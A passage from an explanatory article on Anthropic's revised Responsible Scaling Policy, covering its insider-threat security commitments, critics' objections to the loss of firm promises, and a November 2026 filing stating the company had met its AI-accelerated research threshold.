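Anthropic now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should address, partly because it found that specifying a list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". The industry column does this well for insiders. It covers employees, contractors and "other insiders" with the highest access, so it doesn't need to distinguish basic insiders from sophisticated ones. Anthropic's own column doesn't list any such group that its defenses must withstand.

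The other reason concerned competitors. Anthropic had promised in the earlier policy to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, it argued that if it paused while less careful companies went ahead, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for insider threats. A criminal gang needs only one capable model, so if a rival's engineers are easier to bribe, strict controls at Anthropic may just lead the gang to bribe them instead. But the argument is less persuasive for a company with one of the best models, because a thief who wants a model that good has fewer alternatives.

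Critics objected to the loss of firm promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a later post on the August report, he accepted that developers must sometimes relax their rules, but wanted a much higher bar for doing so in response to a pending event. He also found the Risk Reports more informative than he had expected, and credited Anthropic with revealing problems it did not have to disclose. The contractor lapse supports this point, since it might never have come to light under a policy with fixed levels.

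### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are consistent because version 3.4 of the policy allows Anthropic to count acceleration that it either observes or expects.

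To meet the threshold in this way, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the rate that would occur without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must be likely to lead to still faster progress. Zinner noted that readers lack the forecasts needed to check the judgment, and that the filing does not identify the future models or indicate when Anthropic expects them.

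This threshold is derived from AI R&D-5. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed AI R&D-5 would have needed at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. The old threshold applied to what a particular model could do, so Anthropic would not necessarily be in breach of that rule today, but it would have had to reach that level of security by the time one of the expected models crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer had reached it.

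Version 3.4 requires much less once the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, monitor its AI development comprehensively, and report on its progress subject to outside review. It does not have to show that its defenses would stop an engineer with access, or to pause if they would not. Security roughly at RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders with the highest access remain recommendations.

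That recommendation could become binding if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop a comparably capable model. Anthropic would then have to make a strong argument along the lines of its industry recommendations, and delay development if necessary. If all competitors at this level could make such arguments, a second rule would require Anthropic to match them. Both conditions are hard to establish because they depend on what other companies are building and how well they protect it. Anthropic has not announced that either applies.

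The filing also came before the dates Anthropic had set for its main security goals. In its Roadmap, Anthropic said AI systems might be able to automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. As of October 2026, it aimed to have comprehensive monitoring by 1 January 2027, more than seven weeks after the filing, and a broad set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Since Anthropic based its determination on expected models, it may still finish some of this work before those models exist.

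Zinner reported that Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires a new Risk Report every three to six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027.
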